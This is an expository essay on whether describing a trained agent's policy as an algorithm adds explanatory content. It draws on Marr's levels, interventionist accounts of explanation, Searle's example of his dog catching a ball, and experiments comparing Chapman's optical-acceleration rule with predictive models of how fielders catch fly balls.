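# Does Describing a Trained Agent's Policy as an Algorithm Explain Anything?

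## Policies, algorithms and what an explanation has to add

A trained agent acts on its surroundings by a rule that came from learning, evolution or an automatic search for good performance, and that nobody wrote out for it. A dog that catches a ball is a trained agent, and so is a neural network that has learned to play a video game. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists often describe what such an agent has acquired as an algorithm, meaning a procedure that reaches its output through specified intermediate steps or variables. They might say, for example, that the dog works out where the ball will land and runs there. Critics reply that eyes, neurons and muscles cause the running, and that "working out" is only a new name for those causes. Judging between these views requires knowing what someone claims when they attribute an algorithm to an animal or a network, and what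 an explanation should add to a correct description.

### Policies with and without memory

The rule that takes an agent's observations and memory to its next action is its policy. The most exact vocabulary for policies comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. In the scheme that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent keeps an internal state and passes it to the policy, which returns an action. The environment sends back a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. Sometimes the current observation contains everything that bears on the choice. A noughts-and-crosses board is like this, since a player who has just sat down can choose as well as one who watched the whole game. The policy then needs no memory:

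a_t = π(o_t)

Here o_t is the observation at time step t, a_t is the action and π is the policy.

A ball in flight is different. One still picture shows where the ball is and gives no hint of which way it is going. Murphy calls this condition partial observability, and mentions a rodent or a robot in a maze as examples. A cheap remedy is to hand the policy the last few pictures together; two are enough to work out a speed, though anything that happened before the oldest picture is lost. A recurrent neural network has a more flexible memory. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h_t, from each step to the next:

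h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t)

a_t = π(o_t, h_t)

The function f updates the memory using the latest observation, and π maps the observation and the memory to an action. (Murphy's update also uses the agent's last action.) The navigating agents in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) have policies of this form, except that π outputs a probability for each available action instead of a single action.

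Engineers write the network's layout and its training procedure by hand. Everyone in this debate accepts that the training procedure is an algorithm, but they disagree about the finished policy. Training adjusts the network's parameters, of which there can be millions, to increase the agent's expected total reward. When training stops, the engineers know every parameter and can calculate the agent's action for any observation and hidden state. They also know roughly how well the agent performs in the situations it trained on.

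The engineers do not know what steps the agent takes to get its results. The equations for h_{t+1} and a_t hold equally for a network whose hidden state contains an estimate of the ball's landing point and for one whose hidden state contains no such estimate. Nor can the engineers work out the best possible policy and assume that the agent has found it. Murphy notes that a common family of training methods provably reaches a local optimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves, which can be far from the best. Two networks may also earn the same reward in training and behave differently on the first unfamiliar input. A policy is therefore a rule in a very thin sense, since either a table of responses or an elaborate search through future moves can implement it.

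### Function, algorithm and mechanism

The usual way to sort out these layers comes from David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio proposed that the nervous system needs four nearly independent levels of description. The levels are not fully independent because, on their account, the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. The scheme grew out of earlier work that distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour in the fly's visual system. Poggio recalls that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation.

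Marr's book *Vision* (1982) settled on three levels of analysis. The teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises how a cash register illustrates them. At the computational level, the register adds, and the theory of addition defines what that means: adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors. Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, assign the questions "What is the goal?" and "Why is this the appropriate thing to compute?" to the computational level, and "How?" to the levels below.

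Marr's three levels correspond to a trained agent's input-output function, its algorithm and its causal mechanism. The function pairs each combination of observation and memory with an action. The algorithm gives intermediate steps that produce that pairing. The causal mechanism consists of the physical parts and how they affect one another. The input-output function does not quite match Marr's computational level, because that level also covers the function's purpose, which a list of inputs and outputs does not specify.

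Different algorithms can compute the same function. Rusanen and Lappi describe this as a limit of the computational level, which specifies which output each input should produce but not how to produce it. A cash register could add two numbers by carrying digits, by counting up from the first number by ones, or by using a lookup table, which lists the sum for each pair of numbers and has no intermediate steps. A customer who sees only the totals cannot tell which method the register uses. A customer who also timed the register might be able to, since adding 500 by ones takes longer than adding 2, while carrying digits does not slow down in the same way.

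Algorithms and mechanisms also do not correspond one to one. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues pointed out in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and that one circuit can produce several. They borrow Marr's comparison with flight. Birds flap to fly, and their feathers play some part, but bats fly without feathers and birds can fly without flapping, so studying feathers alone would miss what makes flight possible.

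### Describing, implementing, explaining

Saying that a network "runs" a certain algorithm can amount to any of three claims, and the evidence for one may not be nearly enough to support the next.

The weakest claim is that the algorithm describes the system. This can require almost nothing of the system. Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, gives the example of a rock. Pair the rock's states at three moments, one second apart, with the numbers 5, 7 and 12, and the rock has "added" 5 and 7. The same pairing works for any object that passes through three states. Weather models are a more serious example, since they can predict the weather well without reproducing the internal processes that cause it.

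A stronger claim is that the system implements the algorithm, meaning that it carries the algorithm out. Parts of the system then have to correspond to the algorithm's variables and affect one another as its steps require. On any ordinary understanding, the rock does not meet this condition, because its state at the first second would not have produced a different "sum" if the number had been 6. It is hard to say how strict the correspondence must be, and formal definitions of it, known as causal abstraction, have turned out to allow far more correspondences than they were probably meant to.

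The most important claim here is that the algorithm explains what the agent does. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) distinguish this from the claim that the agent implements the algorithm. They accept a permissive definition of implementation, but add that a true claim of implementation need not explain much, because researchers are hardly ever interested in one fixed set of behaviours. Researchers have seen a small sample of what the agent does and want to know about the rest, including what it will do after more training and on tasks without exact boundaries. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces wear the same expression, and whether those two verdicts agree. If she does this by the general procedure of checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows pointing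 up and down replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails with the arrows, it was wrong to attribute the general procedure to her.

Richmond uses colour vision to show why it matters which computation we attribute to a system. Researchers hold that the brain supports colour vision because it computes differences between the responses of different types of cone cell, and does not merely add them up. If the standards for attributing a computation were so loose that the brain counted as doing both, neither model could yield a distinct prediction.

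Even when a system implements an algorithm, that algorithm may not explain a particular behavior. A robot hand might correctly compute where a ball will land and still miss because its motor has overheated. The hand implements the algorithm throughout, but the overheated motor explains the miss.

### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, called interventionism, makes this last demand precise. As Geiger and colleagues state it, to explain an outcome is to identify what made a difference to it, to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different, and to make some degree of manipulation possible, at least in principle. The basic tool is an intervention, in which someone sets part of the system to a chosen value from outside and observes what follows.

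Interventions distinguish causes from correlates. If the robot had a lamp that lit up whenever the ball was going to land to the right of the hand, an observer could use the lamp to predict the hand's movement perfectly. But forcing the lamp on would not change how the hand moves.

The same contrast can occur inside a computation. Geiger and colleagues compare two small circuits for the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. In the first circuit, one gate checks the first pair, another checks the second, and a final gate checks whether the two results agree. The second circuit also has a gate that checks the first pair, but nothing uses its result; a separate gate takes in all four objects and gives the answer. The two circuits agree on every input. If the first pair differs and the second matches, for example, both answer "no". Forcing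 the gate for the first pair to register a match then changes the first circuit's answer to "yes", but the second circuit still answers "no". To produce the same change in the second circuit, an experimenter has to rewire the gate that takes in all four objects. Someone who only recorded from the two circuits would find a component in each that tracks whether the first pair matches.

The explanatory content of a description is the set of questions about what would happen under other conditions that we can answer with it but not with its rivals. The other conditions may be unfamiliar inputs, interventions on the agent's internals, or further training. If an algorithmic description doesn't let us answer any question that we couldn't already answer without it, it only relabels the process in computational terms.

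An attributed algorithm can have content in this sense and still be false, since the many predictions it makes about interventions can all be wrong.

### A stored landing point

A ball is at position 2 on a line and moves to the right at 3 units a second. It will reach the ground in 2 seconds. A hand at position 5 has to move left or right to meet it. One algorithm for the hand has two steps:

1. Predict the landing point: p = position + speed × time = 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.
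2. Compare p with the hand's position. If p is larger, move right; if it is smaller, move left.

Since 8 is larger than 5, the hand moves right.

Another algorithm compares speeds instead of working out a landing point. The speed that would bring the ball down exactly on the hand is (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5 units a second. The ball is actually moving faster than that, so it will land beyond the hand, and the hand moves right. Algebra shows that the two algorithms produce the same move for every ball still in the air.

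A lookup table can match them both over any finite range. It needs 3,500 rows to cover ten ball positions, seven speeds, five falling times and ten hand positions, with each row ending in "left", "right" or "stay". The table could record the agent's normal behaviour without error.

Now suppose an experimenter sets the agent's stored inner value to 4 without changing the ball or anything the agent sees.

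| Description of the agent | Normal run, hand at 5 | Normal run, hand at 3 | Inner value set to 4, hand at 5 | Inner value set to 4, hand at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the landing point | right | right | left | right |
| Calculates the speed needed | right | right | left | left |
| Lookup table of normal behaviour | right | right | no entry | no entry |

If the inner value of 4 is a landing point, a hand at 5 should move left and a hand at 3 should move right. If it is a needed speed, it already accounts for the hand's position, and the ball's actual speed of 3 is too low wherever the hand is, so both hands should move left. The test with the hand at 3 is therefore the informative one. If a hand at 5 moves left, the experimenter may only have disturbed the mechanism in a way that produces leftward movement. That explanation is much less plausible if the hand moves towards 4 from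 either side.

The table of normal behaviour does not cover any of this, because every row starts with a ball and a hand, not with an altered inner value. This limitation applies to the table as a description of behaviour. An agent could also work internally as a lookup table, with 3,500 physical entries and some means of finding the right one, and an experimenter could intervene on those entries. Changing one would alter the response to one situation and leave the other 3,499 responses unchanged, which again differs from the result of changing a landing point.

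So the algorithm has content that the table lacks. It is harder to show that the algorithm adds anything to a complete account of the agent's physical parts. One could in principle use a list of every neuron and connection to calculate the result of any change to any neuron, including the experimenter's changes. But the list does not identify which possible changes amount to setting the landing point to 4, or state that they all send the hand to the same place.

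### Relabelled causes or hidden structure

On one view, the algorithm adds nothing to the physical explanation. The neurons bring about the movement, and the laws that govern them would bring it about whether or not anybody had ever thought of landing points. "The agent predicts 8" is then only a convenient name for a state of the neurons. John Searle argues similarly about a dog that catches a ball. Romain Brette objects that an algorithm in the proper sense consists of discrete steps, which a continuously changing nervous system need not contain. Other critics accept a mathematical description of the agent but not a computational one. They hold that equations for how the agent's state changes over time, together with the points at which it settles, cover everything the agent does. People who hold this view can grant that an algorithm fits the behaviour perfectly, since they object to it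 on other grounds.

Defenders of computational explanation hold that the algorithm picks out causal structure that a neuron-by-neuron account contains but leaves hidden. Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuroscience that can record and alter every neuron at will, and agree with many earlier authors that it would still be far from understanding thought. Biologists are already close to this position with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Krakauer and colleagues note that biologists have its genome, cell types and complete wiring, but still cannot fully explain how these produce its behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience, including interventions, to a microprocessor running three classic video games. The methods failed to recover how the chip works, although engineers know this exactly. Krakauer and colleagues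 conclude that knowing how to change a system is not enough to understand it. They think careful study of behaviour should usually come first, to suggest which processes to look for in the tissue.

Richmond's view differs from both. He thinks computational explanations of the brain don't need a definition of "computer" that includes brains and excludes rocks. Philosophers have looked for one because they have mostly assumed that such explanations work because the brain is a computer. Physicists describe moving bodies with calculus without asking whether the bodies are "calculizers", and traffic engineers use the equations of fluids without supposing that cars are a liquid. Computer science similarly provides well-understood procedures, and ways of breaking a complicated process into simpler ones, that help scientists describe the causes inside the head. Richmond still requires a model of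 the process itself and not just a prediction of its results, and he quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's point that predicting the rabbit's appearance does not explain the magician's trick. He thinks that what a model commits its users to depends on ordinary scientific knowledge about which parts of the brain are causally relevant, so a neuroscientist would not persuade her colleagues of a theory of memory by pointing out that some mapping connects it to the data. If the fruitful questions turned out to be about how an animal and its environment act on each other, and not about what happens inside the animal, computational tools would become much less useful. On Richmond's view, this would happen without anyone having discovered that the brain is not a computer.

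## A dog or a person catching a ball

John Searle's dog, Ludwig, could usually catch a tennis ball bounced off a wall by leaping up and getting his mouth to where the ball was about to arrive. In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), Searle used Ludwig to argue that many explanations in cognitive science describe behaviour without giving its causes. Researchers had been asking a similar question about baseball players since 1968. They worked out several rules that a fielder might use, and later found ways to test them against each other. Searle does not discuss their work, but it bears directly on his argument.

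### Ludwig and the falling stone

Searle lets cognitive scientists explain behaviour at any level, from molecules up to conscious decisions. His one condition, the causal reality constraint, is that whatever they cite must be real and act as a cause. High-level explanations can meet this condition. For example, when Searle explains his driving in Britain by saying that he follows the rule "Drive on the left", he cites a mental process that neurons produce and that affects where he steers.

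Searle then asks how a follower of Marr would explain Ludwig's catches. On this view, Ludwig has to turn a flat pattern on his retina into muscle contractions that bring his mouth and the ball together, and the explanation is an algorithm for doing so. In Searle's first attempt at such an algorithm, Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule about the angles at which the ball strikes and leaves the wall, and puts his mouth at a point on the ball's parabolic path. The flatness of the path depends on the speed of impact and the ball's elasticity, with some loss to air resistance.

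This explanation requires a dog to do a great deal of mathematics. It also leaves out that Ludwig is a conscious animal trying to do something. Searle suspects that people find the rule attractive because it would predict what Ludwig does, and because an engineer building a robot dog would program something like it. Neither fact shows that Ludwig uses the rule.

A stone that falls off a cliff makes the difficulty plainer. In t seconds it falls a distance

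S = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. All three of Marr's levels seem to apply to it. The stone has the task of reaching the ground in a certain time, an algorithm that matches distances to times, and hardware made of rock, earth and air. If that is enough for information processing, Searle concludes, then everything processes information, and we learn nothing about Ludwig by hearing that he does. (Elsewhere he made the more extreme claim that a wall could count as running a computer program.)

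### Rules that guide and rules that describe

Searle calls behaviour rule-guided when the content of a rule is one of its causes, and rule-described when the rule merely fits. The stone's fall is rule-described, but his driving is rule-guided, and he lists eight features that make it so. The content of the rule acts as a cause, sets a standard by which the driver can go right or wrong, and presents the task in one particular way. The driver could become aware of the rule, understands its terms, can choose to break it, and can interpret it sensibly, for example by swerving round a pothole. The rule also operates in real time, while he is driving. Searle finds only two of these features clearly present in explanations of Marr's kind, the causal role and the particular way of presenting the task, and he doubts that they could exist without the other six.

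One item on the list is a concession to the other side. Searle says two rules can predict the same behaviour even though only one explains it. In a British car, keeping to the left and keeping the steering wheel nearest the centre line result in driving in the same place, but Searle follows only the first rule.

Searle thinks the difference lies in the content of the driver's mind. But it would also show on the road if the driver borrowed a French car, with the steering wheel on the left. The first rule would keep him on the left side of the road, and the second would send him into the oncoming traffic. An observer could find out which rule he follows by changing the car, without asking him. Searle does not mention this kind of test, which matters for Ludwig because nobody can ask a dog which rule he follows.

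Searle refuses to treat computation as a cause mainly because he thinks it depends on an observer. The stone falls the same way whether or not anyone is there, and on his view it computes something only when a person times its fall to work out the height of the cliff. Likewise, a pocket calculator's circuits only change state until someone reads the changes as addition. If defenders of Ludwig's algorithm accept that the computation exists only relative to an observer, it cannot be what makes Ludwig jump. If they say it belongs to Ludwig himself, as long division belongs to a person who does it consciously, then something inside the dog must understand the symbols and carry out the steps. This second option commits the homunculus fallacy, which explains an agent's abilities by supposing a smaller agent inside with abilities of the same kind.

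Searle considers an objection from economics. Money exists only because people treat certain things as money, yet economists give good causal explanations that mention it. He replies that the people who treat it as money are part of what economists study. By contrast, only the scientist treats Ludwig's neurons as symbols, and she is not part of what makes him jump.

At the end of the lecture, Searle proposes a replacement modelled on Darwin. People used to say that a fish has its shape in order to survive in water. Darwin replaced this with two statements: the fish has its shape because of its genes, and fish with that shape survive better than fish without it. Searle wants to treat unconscious rules the same way, including the one people ascribe to the reflex that steadies the gaze. A physical mechanism produces the behaviour, and animals with such mechanisms did better. On this view, Ludwig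 tries to figure out where the ball is going to be and jumps to put his mouth there, without following the parabola rule. In an appendix, Searle adds that some things an agent does are basic, meaning that the agent doesn't do them by means of any other thought or intention. He thinks only neurobiology can explain how the agent does these things.

Searle's account of Ludwig assumes, in passing and without evidence, that the dog estimates where the ball is going to be and acts on that estimate. But there are ways to catch a ball without such an estimate. Whether Ludwig makes one is a question about the steps between seeing and jumping, which Marr's algorithmic level covers.

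### Carrying out a computation without knowing it

Searle reports a common reply that the computation describes the stone, but the stone does not carry it out, because it contains no representations for the computation to work on. He thinks this reply needs definitions of "information", "representation" and "symbol" that do not depend on an observer. He says he has searched much of the literature and found no adequate ones.

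The reply is stronger if it relies on interventions rather than definitions. If the stone computed its position from a stored record of the time, an experimenter should be able to find the record, set it forward and watch the stone skip ahead. The stone has no such record. Its motion depends on its position, its velocity and the forces on it, and saying that it "computes" its path tells someone who knows these nothing more. Ludwig's brain, however, may have a state that varies with where the ball will arrive, and altering that state may redirect his leap. Whether he has such a state doesn't depend on how anyone interprets him.

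Searle could accept this and answer that the state is a piece of neurophysiology, which only an onlooker calls a landing point. He says that he does not consider computational descriptions trivial and that models of reflexes can be useful. He denies that they identify a mental process, or a level of causes separate from the physical structure. The dispute is then narrower than his example of the stone suggests. An intervention could show that this state, and not another, determines where Ludwig jumps, but not that the state means anything to him. Searle's objection holds against someone who claims that the state has meaning for Ludwig, but explaining why he jumped to the left does not require that claim.

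Another reply concerns awareness. In an earlier article, *Consciousness, and cognition*, Searle argued that a mental state must be accessible to consciousness at least in principle. The philosopher Ned Block replied in a commentary, *Consciousness and accessibility* (1990). Block thinks few cognitive scientists care whether unconscious rules count as mental, so long as they represent something. He then asks what "in principle" means. Searle had allowed that a blockage could keep some people who want water from ever becoming aware of that desire. Their desire still counts as accessible, because the same brain state produces awareness in the rest of us.

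Block reverses the example. In some dialects of English, the "ng" in "finger" has a hard g and the "ng" in "singer" does not. One rule that fits is to leave out the hard g in words that come from verbs ending in "ng" and pronounce it in other words with "ng". Ordinary speakers are not aware of this rule, but Block imagines people who are, and who have the same brain state as we do when they apply it. By Searle's reasoning, we are the ones with a blockage, and our rule counts as accessible. A similar story would make any unconscious rule that a cognitive scientist proposed count as accessible.

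Searle would need a stricter meaning of "in principle" to avoid this. However, the argument gives no reason to believe that anybody follows the pronunciation rule. Block offers separate evidence for that, which he describes as weak. If a speaker of the dialect is told that "to bling" means to look under tables, and is asked what to call someone who blings, she says "blinger", with a soft g. Since the word is new to her, she cannot have found it in a memorised list of pronunciations. The result also excludes some alternative rules. It serves the same purpose as the French car, whether or not the speaker could ever become conscious of the rule.

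Block also asks what Searle means by "conscious". If a conscious state is one that a person can reason about and report, then two states could be alike in every internal respect except that the person can talk about only one of them, and it would be odd to call that one mental and not the other. If a conscious state is one that feels like something to the person in it, Searle has to show that unconscious rules don't feel like anything. Block describes an experiment in which people heard a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other except details such as whether the voice was a man's or a woman's, yet its content affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they attended to. Searle answered that he meant subjective awareness. Block would then ask him to prove that unconscious rules lack it, which would be very hard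 to do for a dog.

Bruce Bridgeman, a psychologist who commented on the same article, made the opposite objection. He agreed that biologists should explain talk of purposes in terms of mechanisms and survival, and said that his students already learned to do so. But he saw no reason to stop at unconscious processes, and expected intention itself to break down into simpler parts. If he is right, "Ludwig is trying to catch the ball" is shorthand too, and Searle cannot treat it as the point where psychological explanation ends.

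### What the catcher sees

Chapman showed in a physics journal in 1968 that a fielder could reach a ball without working out where it will land. Suppose the ball flies straight towards him without air resistance, and that it starts and finishes at his eye level. It has a horizontal speed v_x and stays in the air for T seconds. To do that it must start with an upward speed of gT/2, so its height after t seconds is

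y = gt(T − t)/2

If the catcher is standing at the landing point, the ball still has a horizontal distance of v_x(T − t) to cover. Let α be the angle by which he looks up at it. The tangent of this angle is the height divided by the horizontal distance:

tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v_x(T − t)] = gt/(2v_x)

The factor T − t cancels, so tan α goes up by the same amount every second. It does not do so for a catcher who stands in the wrong place. Here are the values for a ball with a horizontal speed of 10 m/s that stays up for 4 seconds:

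| Where the catcher stands | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 5 m too deep | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 5 m too close | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 |

For the catcher who is too deep, the increase falls from 0.36 in one second to 0.20 in the next, so he should run forward. For the one who is too close, the increase more than doubles, so he should run back. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains the rule with an imaginary screen between the fielder and the ball. If the ball's image climbs the screen at a constant speed, the ball will reach him. If the image speeds up, the ball will go over his head, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front of him. Researchers call this change in speed the optical acceleration, and Chapman's strategy is to run so that it stays at zero.

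The strategy also works for a moving catcher. Suppose he runs so that tan α = ct throughout, where c is any constant. His horizontal distance from the ball is then y/(ct). When the ball comes down to eye level, y is zero and ct is not, so the distance is also zero. The catcher who started 5 m too deep would move forward at a steady 1.25 m/s and arrive at the same moment as the ball. He would not need to know the strength of gravity or the ball's speed, size or distance, and he would never store a landing point. The rule has an intermediate variable, the optical acceleration, but it does not directly indicate where the ball will land.

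### Three ways to reach the same place

The rule that Searle made up for Ludwig belongs to the family of theories in which the catcher watches the early part of the flight, predicts the ball's trajectory and goes to where it will land. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues argued that a great fielder like Willie Mays does this, running at full speed to the landing place and waiting there. Mays made his most famous catch in the 1954 World Series, when he turned his back on the ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder.

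Chapman's rule covers only balls that come straight at the fielder. For balls that go to one side, Chapman suggested that the fielder also run so as to keep the ball's horizontal direction constant. In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different strategy, the linear optical trajectory, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel along a straight line. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) expresses this as keeping the ratio tan α / tan β constant, where β is the horizontal angle between the ball's current direction and the place it came from. This strategy controls the sideways and forward parts of the run together, while Chapman's controls them separately. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that both strategies require the fielder to move in a certain way relative to the ball's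 present motion, and that neither requires a forecast.

These theories are hard to tell apart by watching ordinary catches, because all three predict that the fielder will run along a similar path and catch the ball. Similarly, both driving rules keep a British car on the left.

Unusual balls are more useful for telling the two theories apart. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high balls with a lot of spin. Air resistance slows an ordinary fly ball's horizontal motion throughout its flight. With these pop-ups, the force from the spin is greater than the air resistance, and it speeds up the horizontal motion after the highest point. The path can even contain a loop near the top. Professional fielders sometimes dance about underneath such balls, and the paper attributes this to fielders using visual strategies with misleading information. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the pop-up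 work as evidence that fielders go on cancelling optical acceleration even in extreme cases. The dancing alone would not prove this, because a fielder who predicted the path of a normal ball would also go wrong. To support one theory, the path of the fielder's errors has to match it better than the other.

Dogs also seem to keep a moving target on a straight visual line. Shaffer and colleagues fixed small video cameras to the heads of two dogs and filmed what the dogs saw as they chased Frisbees. *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* (2004) reported that the disc's image moved along a straight line at a steady speed. When a disc changed direction sharply, the dog held the old line for as long as it could and then settled into a new one. The sample is small, and chasing a gliding disc is a different problem from jumping at a ball coming off a wall. But this pattern would be unexpected if the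 dog had worked out a landing point once and run to it.

### Changing the ball in mid-flight

A more direct method is to show people balls that follow physically impossible paths. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) did this in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* with eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams. According to Brown University (2010), where the experiment took place, each player wore a head-mounted display and ran freely in a 40-by-40-foot room. The experimenters recorded the positions of the head and glove. On some trials, they made the ball's path impossible by altering its vertical motion in mid-flight.

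An invented example shows how this can distinguish the theories. Suppose the catcher stands where the ball from the table will land. The ball rises normally for 2 seconds to a height of 19.6 m, then falls at a constant 9.81 m/s. It still lands at the catcher's feet after 4 seconds, so a person who worked out the landing point while the ball was rising has no reason to move. But tan α is 19.6/20 at the highest point and 9.81/10 when the ball is 10 m away, so it stays at 0.98 during the fall. A person who uses Chapman's rule sees that tan α has stopped increasing and runs forward, away from the landing point.

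Fink and colleagues found that their players moved as Chapman's rule predicts, and that the results fit neither trajectory prediction nor the linear optical trajectory. The Los Angeles Times (2010) quoted their conclusion that fielders continuously adjust their movement to what they see, without needing an internal model of the ball's trajectory. Warren told Brown University that players "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

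The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a fielder makes one prediction and then runs, but weaker evidence against the idea that he keeps making new ones. When the invented ball suddenly starts to descend at 9.81 m/s, a catcher who expects normal gravity from then on will calculate that it will land about 7.6 m in front of him, so he will run forward, just like the catcher who uses Chapman's rule. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) make this point about the real experiment in *The predictive outfielder*, where they say that under the conditions Fink and colleagues used, their own predictive model is nearly indistinguishable from a rule that cancels optical acceleration and also controls the ball's horizontal direction.

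### Changing gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner therefore looked for a condition in which the two would differ. Their simulated catcher first estimates how much time is left before the ball comes down:

T_c = 2sα̇ / (gθ cos α)

Here s is the ball's real diameter, θ is the angle it spans in the visual field, and α̇ is the rate at which the catcher's line of sight rises. The formula is easiest to follow at launch, when cos α is 1. A ball of known size that looks small must be far away, so s/θ gives its distance. Multiplying this by α̇ gives its upward speed, and the time in the air is twice the upward speed divided by g. The catcher uses the remaining time to estimate where the ball will land, then divides his distance from that spot by the remaining time to find how fast to run. He repeats this as he moves.

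Unlike Chapman's catcher, this one needs a value for gravity. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger, tan α at the landing point rises faster but still at a constant rate, so Chapman's catcher still has no reason to move. A catcher who relies on a remembered value of Earth's gravity will overestimate the time left and run to slightly the wrong place.

The experimenters tested twelve people in virtual reality but excluded one whose eye-tracking data were too noisy. The ball started 40 m away, flew for between 3.15 and 3.85 seconds and landed 3 m from the participant's starting point, in one of ten directions. Gravity and the ball's size were each normal, 10 per cent above normal or 10 per cent below. Each person did ten blocks of 90 trials. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come back to eye level, but were never told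 whether they were right.

When gravity was stronger than normal, people took a more curved path to balls that landed in front of them and a less curved path to balls that landed behind. Aguado and López-Moliner fitted two simulated catchers to the paths under normal gravity, one that made predictions and one that used visual variables as Fink and colleagues proposed. The paths of the catcher that used visual variables changed symmetrically for balls in front and balls behind, unlike people's paths. Extra adjustable parameters did not help. The predictive catcher reproduced people's pattern if its value for gravity was a mixture of about 19 per cent Earth's gravity and 81 per cent the gravity in the display. With that mixture, a person would overestimate a flight of 3.5 seconds under the stronger gravity by only about 0.06 seconds.

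This result is persuasive because of the direction of the errors. The overall fit to people's running speed favours the predictive catcher less strongly. It accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation in speed, against 94 to 96 per cent for its rival. The mixture that fits the paths also does not fit the button presses, which suggest a weight on Earth's gravity closer to 50 per cent. Aguado and López-Moliner think people rely more on memory once the ball has disappeared. This is plausible, but it means that a single setting does not explain both results. The experiment also leaves open whether some other rule based on visual variables could match the paths.

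A successful predictive model also doesn't mean that people carry a simulation of physics in their heads. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that gravity constrains what the visual system can achieve, and that the brain may not represent it as a separate quantity. A formula can contain g even if nothing in the brain corresponds to g alone. To say that a catcher uses the formula as an algorithm, we would need to know which of its variables the catcher's brain represents.

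Other evidence suggests that people combine the two methods. In *Catching What We Can't See*, volunteers used a computer mouse and a button to intercept simulated fly balls, some of which came down as though they were weightless or under double gravity. People pressed too early for the weightless balls, as they would if they expected gravity to pull the balls down. According to *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, they combined prediction with continuous visual correction when they could see the whole flight. They relied mostly on prediction when part of it was hidden, and Chapman's rule can't be used while the ball is out of sight.

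The rule also does not cover a fielder's decision whether to run for the ball. Cancelling optical acceleration will bring him to it if he can run fast enough, but does not show him at the start whether he can. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether a ball is catchable. The rule may still control how someone runs after deciding to go.

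### One policy or two algorithms

Belousov and colleagues argue that a single policy can produce both heuristic and predictive behaviour, which have so far looked like rival explanations of how people catch. They wrote down the problem a catcher faces, including slow reactions and imperfect eyesight, and had a computer work out good actions without starting from a rule for running.

Their simulated catcher never knows exactly where the ball is. It keeps a best estimate of the positions and velocities of the ball and of itself, along with a measure of its uncertainty. Observations improve the estimate, and they improve it most when the catcher looks straight at the ball. At each step the catcher chooses how hard to push in which direction, and how to turn its gaze. Belousov and colleagues set its top speed from Usain Bolt's sprint data and made it slower when it runs backwards. It selects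 the actions that minimise a total cost, which in simplified notation is

J = w₀d² + w₁U_N + w₂τ(U_0 + … + U_{N−1}) + τ(E_0 + … + E_{N−1})

Here d is the predicted distance between catcher and ball when the ball comes down, U_k is the uncertainty at step k, E_k is the penalty for effort at step k, N is the last step, and τ is the length of a step. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each term matters. The catcher plans a complete run from its current estimate, takes the first step, observes again and makes a new plan.

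This procedure is predictive, and J includes nothing about keeping an angle steady, yet the catcher behaved as the heuristics require. Belousov and colleagues copied the conditions of an earlier experiment with people, in which the ball flew 15 m in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 m from the landing point. In the simulation, tan α rose at a constant rate, as Chapman's rule requires. The ball's horizontal direction stayed constant to within 5 degrees, and tan β stayed proportional to tan α, as the linear optical trajectory requires. The catcher also ran along a curve, as people do. All of this still held when they doubled every distance in the simulation. Rothkopf and Hayhoe emphasise in *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) that the model neither measures nor represents any of the angles in the heuristics.

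A steady rise in tan α is therefore poor evidence that a catcher uses Chapman's rule, because a catcher who predicts where the ball will land can produce it too. The same caution applies to the straight lines in the films shot from the dogs' heads.

The simulation also suggests why good catching so often looks reactive. When the ball's path is hard to predict, a forecast made several seconds ahead is little better than a guess, so the catcher does better to keep watching and adjusting. Prediction helps more when the path is reliable or when the catcher's reaction time is a large part of the flight time. If the ball is too fast to reach by running sideways or backwards, the simulated catcher turns away from it and sprints, as Mays did. Belousov and colleagues say that the heuristics fail in this case.

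In these simulations, "heuristic" and "prediction" name two kinds of behaviour that one policy produces under different conditions. The catcher updates its estimate and plans again in the same way whether it watches the ball or turns its back. But the words still name different algorithms when they describe what happens inside a real person or dog. Chapman's rule computes optical acceleration, and a predictive algorithm computes a future position. The two lead to different movements if they are given the wrong value for gravity or interrupted when the ball disappears. The catching experiments changed what people saw rather than these values directly, so they give only indirect evidence about the intermediate steps.

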